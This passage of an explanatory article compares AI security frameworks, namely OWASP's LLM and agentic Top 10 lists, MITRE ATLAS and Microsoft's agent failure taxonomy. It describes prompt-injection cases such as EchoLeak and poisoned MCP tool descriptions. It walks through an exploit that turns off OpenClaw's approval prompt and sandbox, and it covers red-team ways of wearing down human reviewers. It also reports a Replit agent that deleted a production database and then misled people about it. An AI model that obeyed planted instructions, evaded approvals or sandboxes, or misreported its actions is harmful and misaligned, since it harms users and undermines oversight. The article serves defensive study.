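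### How OWASP made the ranking

The first two editions depended on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail. In the ranking, it gave three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one-quarter to the incident data.

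Wilson said this was the first time the project had enough data to affect the ranking. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders kept the vote dominant because the list is meant to reflect consensus, and one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought giving the data a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differed widely.

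The table below shows how such a weighting works. All its scores, out of 100, are invented.

| Entry | Vote score | Incident score | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 95 | 5 | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 | 72.5 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 70 | 70 | 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 90 | 41.25 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 45 | 20 | 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 20 | 38.75 |

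With these numbers, Misinformation moves above an entry that did much better in the vote, but it still ranks far from the top. Prompt Injection stays first only because its lead in the vote is so large.

A weighted average of places instead of scores would not have produced OWASP's order. Prompt Injection came first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the data, so its average place would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which Invicti describes as the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree, would average about 2 and come first. The published order therefore depends either on the gaps between scores as well as the rankings, or on a judgement the project leaders made after the calculation.

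### What moved, and why

| Entry | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
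| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

The new method makes these changes harder to interpret. An entry may have moved because the risk grew, because voters changed their minds, or because incidents now count. The rise of Excessive Agency has the best support, since Invicti reports that voters and incident records agreed on it. NTTデータ先端技術 adds that OWASP hardly changed the text of the entry, and concludes that a danger people had already foreseen has now begun to appear in practice. (OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, for cases where the model acts on its own account and is more than a component.)

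Unbounded Consumption rose further in the ranking than Excessive Agency, which Invicti calls the biggest climber. OWASP used to describe Unbounded Consumption mainly as a way to take a service offline. It now emphasises attacks in which a request that takes little effort to send triggers a large amount of computation, a problem that has grown with models that reason at length and call many tools.

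Improper Output Handling fell furthest, even though OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent and that it was still unsafe. The list ranks risks relative to one another, so an entry can fall while its risk stays the same or increases. The drop is therefore not a reason to give output checks less priority in an application that writes web pages or runs code.

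### Why the votes and the incidents disagreed

Prompt Injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", which it explained in a quote published by Infosecurity Magazine: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the incident count understates the risk.

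The explanation is plausible but hard to test with the incident data, because a low count would show that defences work and a high count would show that the danger is great, so either would support a high rank. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure still ranks high in the incident data. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, most of the defences' effect would have to come from protections outside the model. Counting both attempted and successful attacks at companies with strong and weak defences would provide better evidence.

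Prompt injections may also go unreported. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely used products, whose users need to know that a fix is available. When someone tricks a single shop's assistant, there is no patch for anyone else to install, and the shop may keep quiet or never notice.

People may also classify prompt injections by their consequences. A report on the support-ticket attack would probably start with the stolen code, so a classifier could reasonably put it under Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency. This would lower the count for Prompt Injection and raise the counts for those two entries, where the data and the vote appear to agree well.

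Classifiers also make mistakes, particularly with short or vague records. Random errors would make the differences between categories less clear, but a consistent error, such as always choosing the first harm listed in a record, could lower a whole category's rank. People could reread a random sample and note each incident's cause and consequence separately to estimate how much of the gap comes from filing and classification.

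Several of these explanations may be true at once. Misfiling seems especially likely, because prompt injection is a method of attack and incident reports tend to begin with the harm. Invicti concludes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working", but the counts can't show that, and they are equally poor evidence that prompt injection is rare.

Misinformation shows the widest disagreement on the list, ranking near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident record. OWASP's explanation is that applications now use model output to call tools, write code and approve requests, so a wrong answer can become a wrong action. Invicti suggests that voters were still thinking of chatbots that could show a user a wrong answer but not act on it.

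The voters may instead have seen misinformation as outside their job, since many security specialists think of that job as stopping attackers, and a model can make things up without one. A database of AI harms will also contain many false answers because any user can notice and report them, whereas few users could recognise a poisoned embedding. Misinformation could therefore be more visible than other risks as well as more common than voters think.

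Patel pointed out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has done harm. A weighted average of the two measures neither. The separate results are more useful for planning than the combined rank. A risk that worries experts but rarely appears in the record needs better detection and continued defence, while one that appears often but worries few people probably gets too little money and staff.

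### Two objections to the list

Critics can fairly say that the list mixes different kinds of thing. Prompt Injection is a cause, Sensitive Information Disclosure is a consequence, and Excessive Agency is a design fault. The support-ticket attack involves all three, so it is hard to rank them against each other as separate risks.

Eric describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the list's entries in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, and the centre contains three kinds of final harm. Between them are four entries that usually make an attack worse, which are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. Their dashed outlines indicate that each can belong to more than one ring. Attackers work inwards, while defenders start from the harm they most need to prevent and work outwards. The diagram makes the list a better guide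 to design, because a team can stop an attack at any ring. It does not settle which entry an incident should be counted under when it passes through all three rings. Ranking different kinds of entry together matters little to a team using the list as a checklist, but it is a good reason not to read much into a difference of one or two places.

The other objection is that security companies involved with OWASP can gain customers when a risk they address moves up the list. OWASP (2026) announced the security companies F5 and WitnessAI as new Gold Sponsors in September, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver Sponsors. Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said that Excessive Agency's new rank "tells enterprises where to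 start".

None of this shows that a sponsor changed the ranking, and people who work for security companies often know the attacks best. Hundreds of practitioners contributed, and the incident data now provide some check on their opinions, though a limited one, because incidents have only a quarter of the weight and the project built the classifiers that sorted them. Much of the advice also requires no purchase, since a team can remove a tool or narrow a permission by itself. OWASP also insists that models will be fooled, which is awkward for anyone who sells a filter and promises it will prevent this. A breakdown of the votes by employer would test the objection more directly.

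## What does MITRE ATLAS record?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) records what attackers do to AI systems, step by step. For the support-ticket attack, an analyst can list the planted text, the assistant's use of its tools and the theft of the code as separate steps, each with its own identifier, whereas OWASP's volunteers have to decide which of ten entries the attack belongs to. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a free website and a public data file, and does not rank the entries.

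### The ATT&CK model

MITRE copied the design of ATLAS from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK consists of tables called matrices. Each column is a tactic, an attacker's immediate aim, such as Initial Access (getting in) or Credential Access (stealing passwords and keys). The cells below it are techniques, the methods for reaching that aim, such as phishing for Initial Access. A sub-technique is a narrower version, such as phishing with an attached file, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did, down to the commands.

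One technique can serve several tactics, and different techniques often use the same low-level operations. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) concludes that an analyst cannot reliably assign a single action to a technique when viewing it in isolation. For example, reading a password file may be theft or routine administration, and the analyst needs to see the steps before and after it to tell which.

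ATLAS has 16 tactics. MITRE took 14 of them from ATT&CK and added AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how an attacker reaches the model, whether by querying a public service or obtaining the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or building a backdoor. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS*, a guide for security analysts, describes how, in 2020, Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find flaws) tested an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATT&CK had no entries for this kind of attack on a model.

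Most attacks on AI also involve ordinary intrusion, so analysts often need both ATLAS and ATT&CK, but the links between them are incomplete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), a study of 333 ATT&CK techniques, found explicit ATLAS cross-references for 33 and had to infer the rest from the tactics. The tactics no longer match exactly. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the late May release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic.

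### Growth since 2020

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix dates from October 2020. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021, with a website and, according to MITRE (2021), 13 case studies. ATLAS has grown fastest since autumn 2025.

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
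| 5.0.0 | Autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The figures for 5.0.0 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and those for 5.1.0 from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. The number of techniques rose by about half between release 5.0.0 and May 2026, and the number of case studies by almost three-quarters. The tactic that returned the total to 16 was probably Lateral Movement (moving from one system to another), because it is the highest-numbered tactic.

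Published technique counts for the same release can differ widely. EC-Council, a training company, counts 170 techniques and CyberDefenders about 101, because EC-Council includes sub-techniques. MITRE now names releases by year and month, and a citation should include that date as well as the identifier.

### AI in ATT&CK

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Attackers also use AI against ordinary targets, and MITRE has begun to record this in ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the ATT&CK release of 13 October 2026 added techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled". That release also added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

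Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used ATT&CK to analyse 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and for 482 "sub-techniques". That count probably includes some full techniques, since ATT&CK's main matrix had only 475 sub-techniques in April 2026. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the study is better evidence of the range of uses than of how common each one is.

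### What one record contains

AI Agent Context Poisoning, which MITRE added in release 5.0.0, is a typical technique. An attacker plants instructions or false information in text that an agent stores and consults later. The table combines the technique's identifier with details from MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0080 |
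| Tactic | Persistence (keeping a foothold) |
| Sub-techniques | Memory; Thread |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| Mitigations | Six: guardrails for generative AI; logs of the system's activity; "Memory Hardening"; keeping the agent's components apart; limits on the permissions of privileged agents; the same for agents with a single user |
| Flaw in OpenClaw | The agent stores web text, users' commands and add-ons' output together, without trust levels or expiry dates |

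The Memory sub-technique concerns what an agent carries into later conversations, while Thread concerns a single conversation. If the kettle shop's assistant kept a memory across conversations, a hostile review it read on Monday could still affect its answers to other customers on Friday.

Mitigations and case studies have their own identifiers, which begin with AML.M and AML.CS respectively. One mitigation can apply to many techniques, and most techniques have several mitigations. Since October 2021, the technique pages have also used examples from the case studies to show what particular attackers or researchers did.

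ATLAS's mitigations are broad. A team that wants to apply "Memory Hardening", for example, still has to work out what to change and how to tell whether the change is adequate. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had to add these details when they turned ATLAS into an automatic assessment. They scored each project's safeguards from 0 to 3 on evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, wrote their own mapping from those safeguards to ATLAS mitigations, and used rules to calculate how feasible each technique was. They tested this on five open-source projects, then recalculated with a chosen set of safeguards raised to the top score. For KServe, software that runs AI models, the combined index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184. The worst technique's score did not improve, because it depended on safeguards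 outside the chosen set, a gap that a team could easily miss by counting the mitigations it has adopted.

### Technique maturity

In release 5.0.0, MITRE gave each technique in the matrix a maturity level. Before that, the matrix did not distinguish techniques shown only in a laboratory from those criminals already use.

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
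- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

The ATLAS website can now filter techniques by level. MITRE's table for OpenClaw has 14 rows of techniques, and MITRE rates most of them Demonstrated and none Feasible. It rates supply-chain compromise and the theft of data through an agent's tools as Realized.

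MITRE uses maturity in the OpenClaw report as a proxy for real-world likelihood. The proxy is crude because a technique is rated Realized whether criminals have used it once or use it every day. The rating also applies to the technique in general, so a technique Realized against coding agents may be impossible against a chatbot with no tools. Filtering by maturity still helps a team with little time to separate attacks that have already happened from those that exist only in papers.

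Some ATLAS case studies are demonstrations by researchers, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. For example, PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a copy of one ATLAS case study, labels the case an "Exercise". The record describes a real vulnerability but no criminal or victim.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat services. It can run commands, use its owner's accounts and install add-ons called skills. In early 2026 security researchers published a series of attacks on it, and MITRE wrote case studies on four of them.

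| Case study | Date | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet, which exposed stored credentials and let an outsider give the agent orders |
| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | A skill in a public registry contained a hidden prompt that led to code running on the user's computer |
| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer |
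| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | A web page could inject instructions that persisted and let an attacker send new commands later |

The one-click attack, which has the vulnerability number CVE-2026-25253, takes milliseconds to run, yet its ATLAS record has nine steps.

1. Resource Development (two steps): the researchers prepare the attack.
2. Execution: the victim clicks a link, and a script on the researchers' page runs in the victim's browser.
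3. Credential Access: the script obtains the key to the victim's copy of OpenClaw.
4. Defense Evasion: it gets around a restriction that should keep outside websites away from the agent.
5. Privilege Escalation: it logs in with the stolen key.
6. Defense Evasion: it turns off the setting that asks the user before a dangerous command runs.
7. Privilege Escalation: it turns off the sandbox, the closed environment that separates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer.
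8. Execution: the attacker can now run commands on the computer itself.

Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation each occur twice, so an attack need not move across the matrix from left to right. None of the steps belongs to AI Model Access or AI Attack Staging, and the attacker did not have to deceive the model. The flaw was an ordinary web software flaw. It was so serious because the affected software was an agent with wide permissions, and an attacker could switch off its safeguards remotely.

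A step-by-step record shows where a defender could have stopped the attack. If OpenClaw had required its owner's approval at the computer before changing the safety settings, the stolen key would have been much less useful to the attacker. ATLAS did not yet include that advice. MITRE's table listed the mitigations for malicious links, changes to an agent's configuration and escape from the sandbox as "Still Under Investigation".

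MITRE also looked for steps that the attacks had in common. The team matched each action to a technique, drew the four attack sequences as one graph and noted the points they shared. The most common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools and changes to its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these shared points "chokepoint techniques", on which attackers rely.

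Strictly, a chokepoint is a step that every path has to cross, so a common step may not qualify. In three of the four cases, the attacker steered the agent with text typed into its chat window, hidden in a skill or placed on a web page. A perfect defence against prompt injection would have stopped those three but not the one-click attack. Four demonstrations in ten days are also too few to show which techniques are "likeliest", especially since researchers choose targets that interest them. The graph is still a good way to decide what to fix in OpenClaw, because one change at a shared step can interrupt several known attacks. OpenClaw's community has since organised its draft threat model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, around ATLAS.

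### Who writes the entries

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study through the ATLAS website. Much of the recent material comes from companies. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in release 5.0.0, whose change log lists seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques. In the first update of 2026, Zenity contributed to five more techniques, including AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), in which a web page lures an agent browsing for a user into clicking a link or copying harmful code.

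Another of the five, AI Service API (AML.T0096), comes from a case study that Zenity helped to write about a backdoor called SesameOp. Malicious software on a victim's computer usually has to contact its operator for orders, and defenders look for traffic to suspicious servers. SesameOp's operators sent the orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, an ordinary service for building AI applications, so the traffic looked legitimate. MITRE made the general method a technique that analysts can now apply to other attacks.

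The other main source is the Secure AI project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre that does research with member organisations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 contributors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens, a hospital company and five banks. Since 2024 the project has helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It has also written scripts for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and helped MITRE move to monthly releases.

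A security company has a commercial reason to want its speciality in the matrix, as with OWASP's list. Contributors have to show that a technique works, which limits this influence, but companies can still submit mostly the attacks that their products detect. The banks and the hospital company are a useful counterweight because they have to defend against whatever attackers use.

### Does ATLAS lag behind attackers?

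Critics rightly say that ATLAS cannot warn of an attack that nobody has tried, because MITRE adds only techniques that someone has already shown to work. But MITRE now documents new attacks faster than it used to. Its update page lists only three updates in 2024, with a seven-month gap between March and October. In contrast, MITRE published its report on the OpenClaw investigation, which identified seven new techniques, on 9 February 2026, 15 days after the earliest case and six days after the latest. The Feasible level also lets MITRE include laboratory results before criminals use them.

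OpenClaw was a favourable test, however, because researchers had published their attacks in detail. An attack that its victim keeps secret will take longer to reach ATLAS, if it ever does. Mitigations also take longer to add than descriptions of attacks, and they are missing for the one-click attack. The evidence requirement is worth these delays, because without it the matrix would fill up with speculation and a team couldn't tell which entries deserved its time.

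### Does it cover movement between agents?

Companies increasingly connect several agents so that one can pass work to another. An attacker who controls one agent may then be able to influence the rest. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival framework, rates ATLAS "No" for coverage of "multi-agent/tools" and gives Cisco's framework a "Yes" in every row of the same table. The "No" was better justified for movement between agents, but it was already too harsh for tools in December 2025, since ATLAS release 5.0.0 had techniques for misusing an agent's tools and stealing data through them.

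Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, against 193 threats to multi-agent systems in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They report that no framework covered a majority of the threats in any of their nine categories. But they used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats and had an expert review them for plausibility, so the list includes threats that nobody has yet carried out. A catalogue that requires evidence will score poorly on such a test even if it is up to date.

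MITRE has since filled part of the gap, so a flat "No" is out of date. *SoK* (2026), an October survey of prompt injection, compares its own classification with the 2026 version of ATLAS and lists an ATLAS technique called "autonomous AI agent communication", with two sub-techniques. ATLAS also has LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), in which a prompt makes a model repeat the prompt in its output so that it can reach the next model that reads that output.

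The coverage is still thin. These are two techniques out of more than 100, and the Lateral Movement tactic was not designed for attacks between agents. CyberDefenders describes it as an attacker's progress through a network towards the AI system, but an attacker who has taken over one agent is already inside and wants to reach the next. Suppose a hostile review makes the kettle shop's assistant ask a separate refund agent to pay a stranger. An analyst could record the injection and the payment in detail, but would have few entries for the step between them, in which the refund agent accepts the request because it came from another of the shop's agents.

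## What threats do agents add?

An agent can act on its own wrong answer, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only when a person or another program relies on it. An agent holds credentials, such as the access token for a company's order system, so other software treats its requests as coming from an authorised user. It also chooses which tools to call. It may keep notes between sessions, so a false statement from one conversation can influence its work long afterwards. It may also take instructions from other agents, as the kettle shop's refund agent did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the design of memory, tool authorisation and delegation can contain or amplify an agent's vulnerabilities.

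*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an agent with a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text leads the agent to count valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outside address. Its permissions allow all of these calls, so a simple access check would not stop them. The model could also delete the same records without an attacker if it misread the dates.

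Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools and data. A company that offers tools through MCP runs a server that sends the agent a written description of each tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the model uses this description to decide whether to call the tool, and that the protocol does not check the description. Whoever writes it can therefore influence the agent without changing any of the agent's code. Text that a tool fetches can also influence the agent. In a 2025 case recounted in *MCP-38*, an assistant read a malicious file in a public code repository, and the file's text led it to copy data out of private repositories.

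### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published a taxonomy, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. Guides to threat modelling and secure development followed. The shorter OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, meant as a starting point, came out on 9 December 2025, although its title is dated 2026. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), also covered version 1.1 of the taxonomy, which the initiative had revised to match the Top 10. Sotiropoulos co-leads the initiative.

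OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research and input from over 100 people. The initiative also took public comments and consulted organisations including NIST, Airbus and JPMorgan. Its review board included Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team. The table groups the ten entries by target.

| Target | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
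| Goal | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's aim with the attacker's |
| Goal | ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting |
| Tools | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| Tools | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code |
| Identity | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have inherited |
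| Memory | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or current input steers later decisions |
| Supply chain | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or outside agent that the system loads while running brings in harmful behaviour |
| Communication between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged, altered or replayed messages |
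| Communication between agents | ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent and does more harm at each step |
| Human trust | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds reliable |

A few of Sotiropoulos's slides still use draft names, such as "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01, so the numbers are safer to search for.

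EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is OWASP's example of a hijacked goal. In the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker emails a company and hides instructions in the message. An employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot reads the instructions and uses the employee's permissions to send earlier emails and attachments to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

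Identity problems often arise when one agent hands work to another. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for managing a company's code. During a handover, the token leaks to an agent that should have less authority. An attacker who can reach only that agent then gets it to make a private repository public. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

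One entry can also lead to the next. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and finally a person trusting the result. To limit such chains, OWASP recommends "least agency", giving an agent only as much independence as it needs for a safe, bounded task.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten "are not theoretical risks", but they name a specific case for only six. The other four are ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09, and three of those concern trust between agents or between agents and people. The evidence for these four was thinner, but that doesn't make them unlikely, since companies had deployed few multi-agent systems by 2025. The announcement gives no formula like the one behind the 2026 LLM list, so the order of the entries deserves less weight than their content.

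### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (April 2025) introduced a different scheme eight months before OWASP's list. Microsoft's red team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system could fail and working out the consequences. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* applies the method to current agents and to designs that Microsoft expected in future.

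The taxonomy separates new failures, which occur only in agentic systems, from existing ones that agents make more likely or more harmful. It also separates security failures from safety failures. For example, agent impersonation is a new security failure, and memory poisoning is an existing one. The new safety failures include organisational knowledge loss, in which a company hands so much work to agents that its staff can no longer do it. OWASP's agentic list has no entry for this failure.

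Microsoft issued version 2.0 of its taxonomy of agent failure modes in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains that the first version was largely a forecast, and that the red team had since spent a year attacking deployed agents. Agents had also spread quickly. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, and researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025. The revision adds seven failure modes, which the table matches to OWASP's entries by comparing definitions.

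| Added in version 2.0 | What happens | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool description brings in harmful instructions | ASI04 |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final aim | ASI01 |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and a coordinating agent believes it | ASI03, ASI07 |
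| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An image, or text too small for people to read, gives instructions to an agent that works through a screen | ASI01 |
| Session context contamination | Early input biases later steps, though no single step triggers a safeguard | ASI06 |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A hostile server poisons its tool descriptions or overrides a trusted server | ASI02, ASI04 |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its memory or the rules for human approval | LLM08:2026, in the LLM list |

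Most of the additions therefore have a near match in OWASP's list. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Microsoft staff reviewed OWASP's list and Microsoft's first version cited OWASP's taxonomy.

The red team's results are more independent. The team bypassed human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure. Sometimes the testers wore reviewers down with requests until they approved without much thought. They also split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor for review, and took advantage of systems that did not ask for approval every time. These results support OWASP's inclusion of human trust, for which its announcement named no case. Microsoft recommends building each approval request from the agent's actual tool calls, because the agent's description may mislead the reviewer.

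Agents often revealed their tools and internal rules when testers just asked. Microsoft says that such a leak from a chatbot mostly embarrasses the owner, but that an attacker can learn from an agent's leak which actions are available and what triggers a request for approval. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such leaks. Microsoft gives no figures for how often each failure occurred, only phrases such as "high frequency", so other companies can't use the results to estimate their own risk.

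Separating new failures from existing ones helps a team work out which of its current tests still apply, but the boundary is not sharp. Microsoft compares inter-agent trust escalation to the confused deputy problem in older software. Attackers can now cause the confusion in ordinary language, but an old remedy still applies. The kettle shop's refund agent should check cryptographic proof of who sent a request, and should not grant permissions just because another agent says it has a certain role.

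### How researchers derive classes of multi-agent threats

*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a general survey of threats to agents and defences against them, includes a classification for systems whose agents work across different organisations. The survey takes an earlier taxonomy by Ko and colleagues and rearranges it according to what an attacker would do. This produces six classes:

- impersonation and role abuse
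- coordination manipulation
- knowledge and learning manipulation
- inference and policy evasion
- accountability obfuscation
- confidentiality and integrity breaches

Impersonation and role abuse would cover an outsider's agent that poses as the kettle shop's assistant to get a refund. It also includes collusion, in which several malicious agents agree with one another until the honest ones accept their view. OWASP's list mentions collusion only as something rogue agents may do. Malicious agents are harder to detect when the organisations involved have competing interests, because an agent that acts against the group may appear to be serving its owner.

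Regrouping published threats organizes them but doesn't show which ones occur. Shen and colleagues tried to address this for MCP in four phases. They went through the protocol and asked at each point what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks and earlier research, then kept only those that someone had carried out in a laboratory or a working system. They grouped the remaining 38 threats by type of remedy. Their evidence rule resembles the one for ATLAS and has the same drawback. The taxonomy also covers only MCP.

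*When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a September 2026 *SoK* (a "systematisation of knowledge", like the October survey of prompt injection), draws on 197 works and follows an attack from start to finish. It examines how an attacker's influence passes between agents that act for different parties, what that influence can then reach, and whether a defence closes the path. This suits the refund case because it focuses on the handover, for which ATLAS has few entries. According to the survey, a successful attack in a benchmark does not show that the same failure is common in real systems.

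These academic schemes have so far developed alongside the practitioners' lists. Poireault (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that OWASP had formed an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with everyday security operations.

### Failures that are hard to classify

Suppose a company uses several agents to defend its network. One mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack, and the others accept its alert and start shutting down parts of the network, causing an outage. Sotiropoulos uses this example for ASI08, Cascading Failures. In its lesson *Cascading Failures*, the security company Snyk applies ASI08 only when a fault spreads to other agents, sessions or systems and does measurable harm there. A fault that stays with one agent is classified under its original cause, such as poisoned memory or a forged message. A useful incident report would name both the original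 cause and the spread, since correcting the first agent's mistake would not stop the others from trusting its next one. Microsoft's inter-agent trust escalation does not fit this case because no agent was compromised.

Any scheme that starts from an attacker's goal has trouble classifying harm that involves no attacker. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about the deletion. OWASP files this under ASI10, which also covers agents hijacked by an attacker. Such cases can also fit Microsoft's category of safety failures. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) classifies them more clearly by sorting threats by source. Endogenous threats come from the agent's own flaws, such as poor reasoning or losing track of its context, and exogenous threats come from outside adversaries. Interaction threats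 arise from feedback between the agent and its surroundings.

Sorting by source helps analysts choose the right remedy, because a filter for hostile text can't correct bad reasoning. But it is the hardest method to apply soon after an incident. A deleted database looks the same whether the model made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction, and an analyst may need complete logs to tell which. The analyst can file the incident under ASI10 immediately, but that label gives little information about the cause.

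The third difficulty is that an attacker can spread an attack over several conversations. They might tell the kettle shop's assistant in one conversation that a certain customer is a trade partner, and in another that trade partners don't have to return goods before getting a refund. If the assistant remembers both, a later request for a refund may succeed. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would probably miss the attack.

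OWASP puts this under ASI06, which covers both the agent's current input and its long-term memory. Microsoft distinguishes session context contamination, which builds up within one session, from memory poisoning, which can affect later sessions (ATLAS similarly distinguishes its Thread and Memory sub-techniques). Neither label indicates whether the attacker planted one false record or assembled the attack from many harmless-looking pieces.

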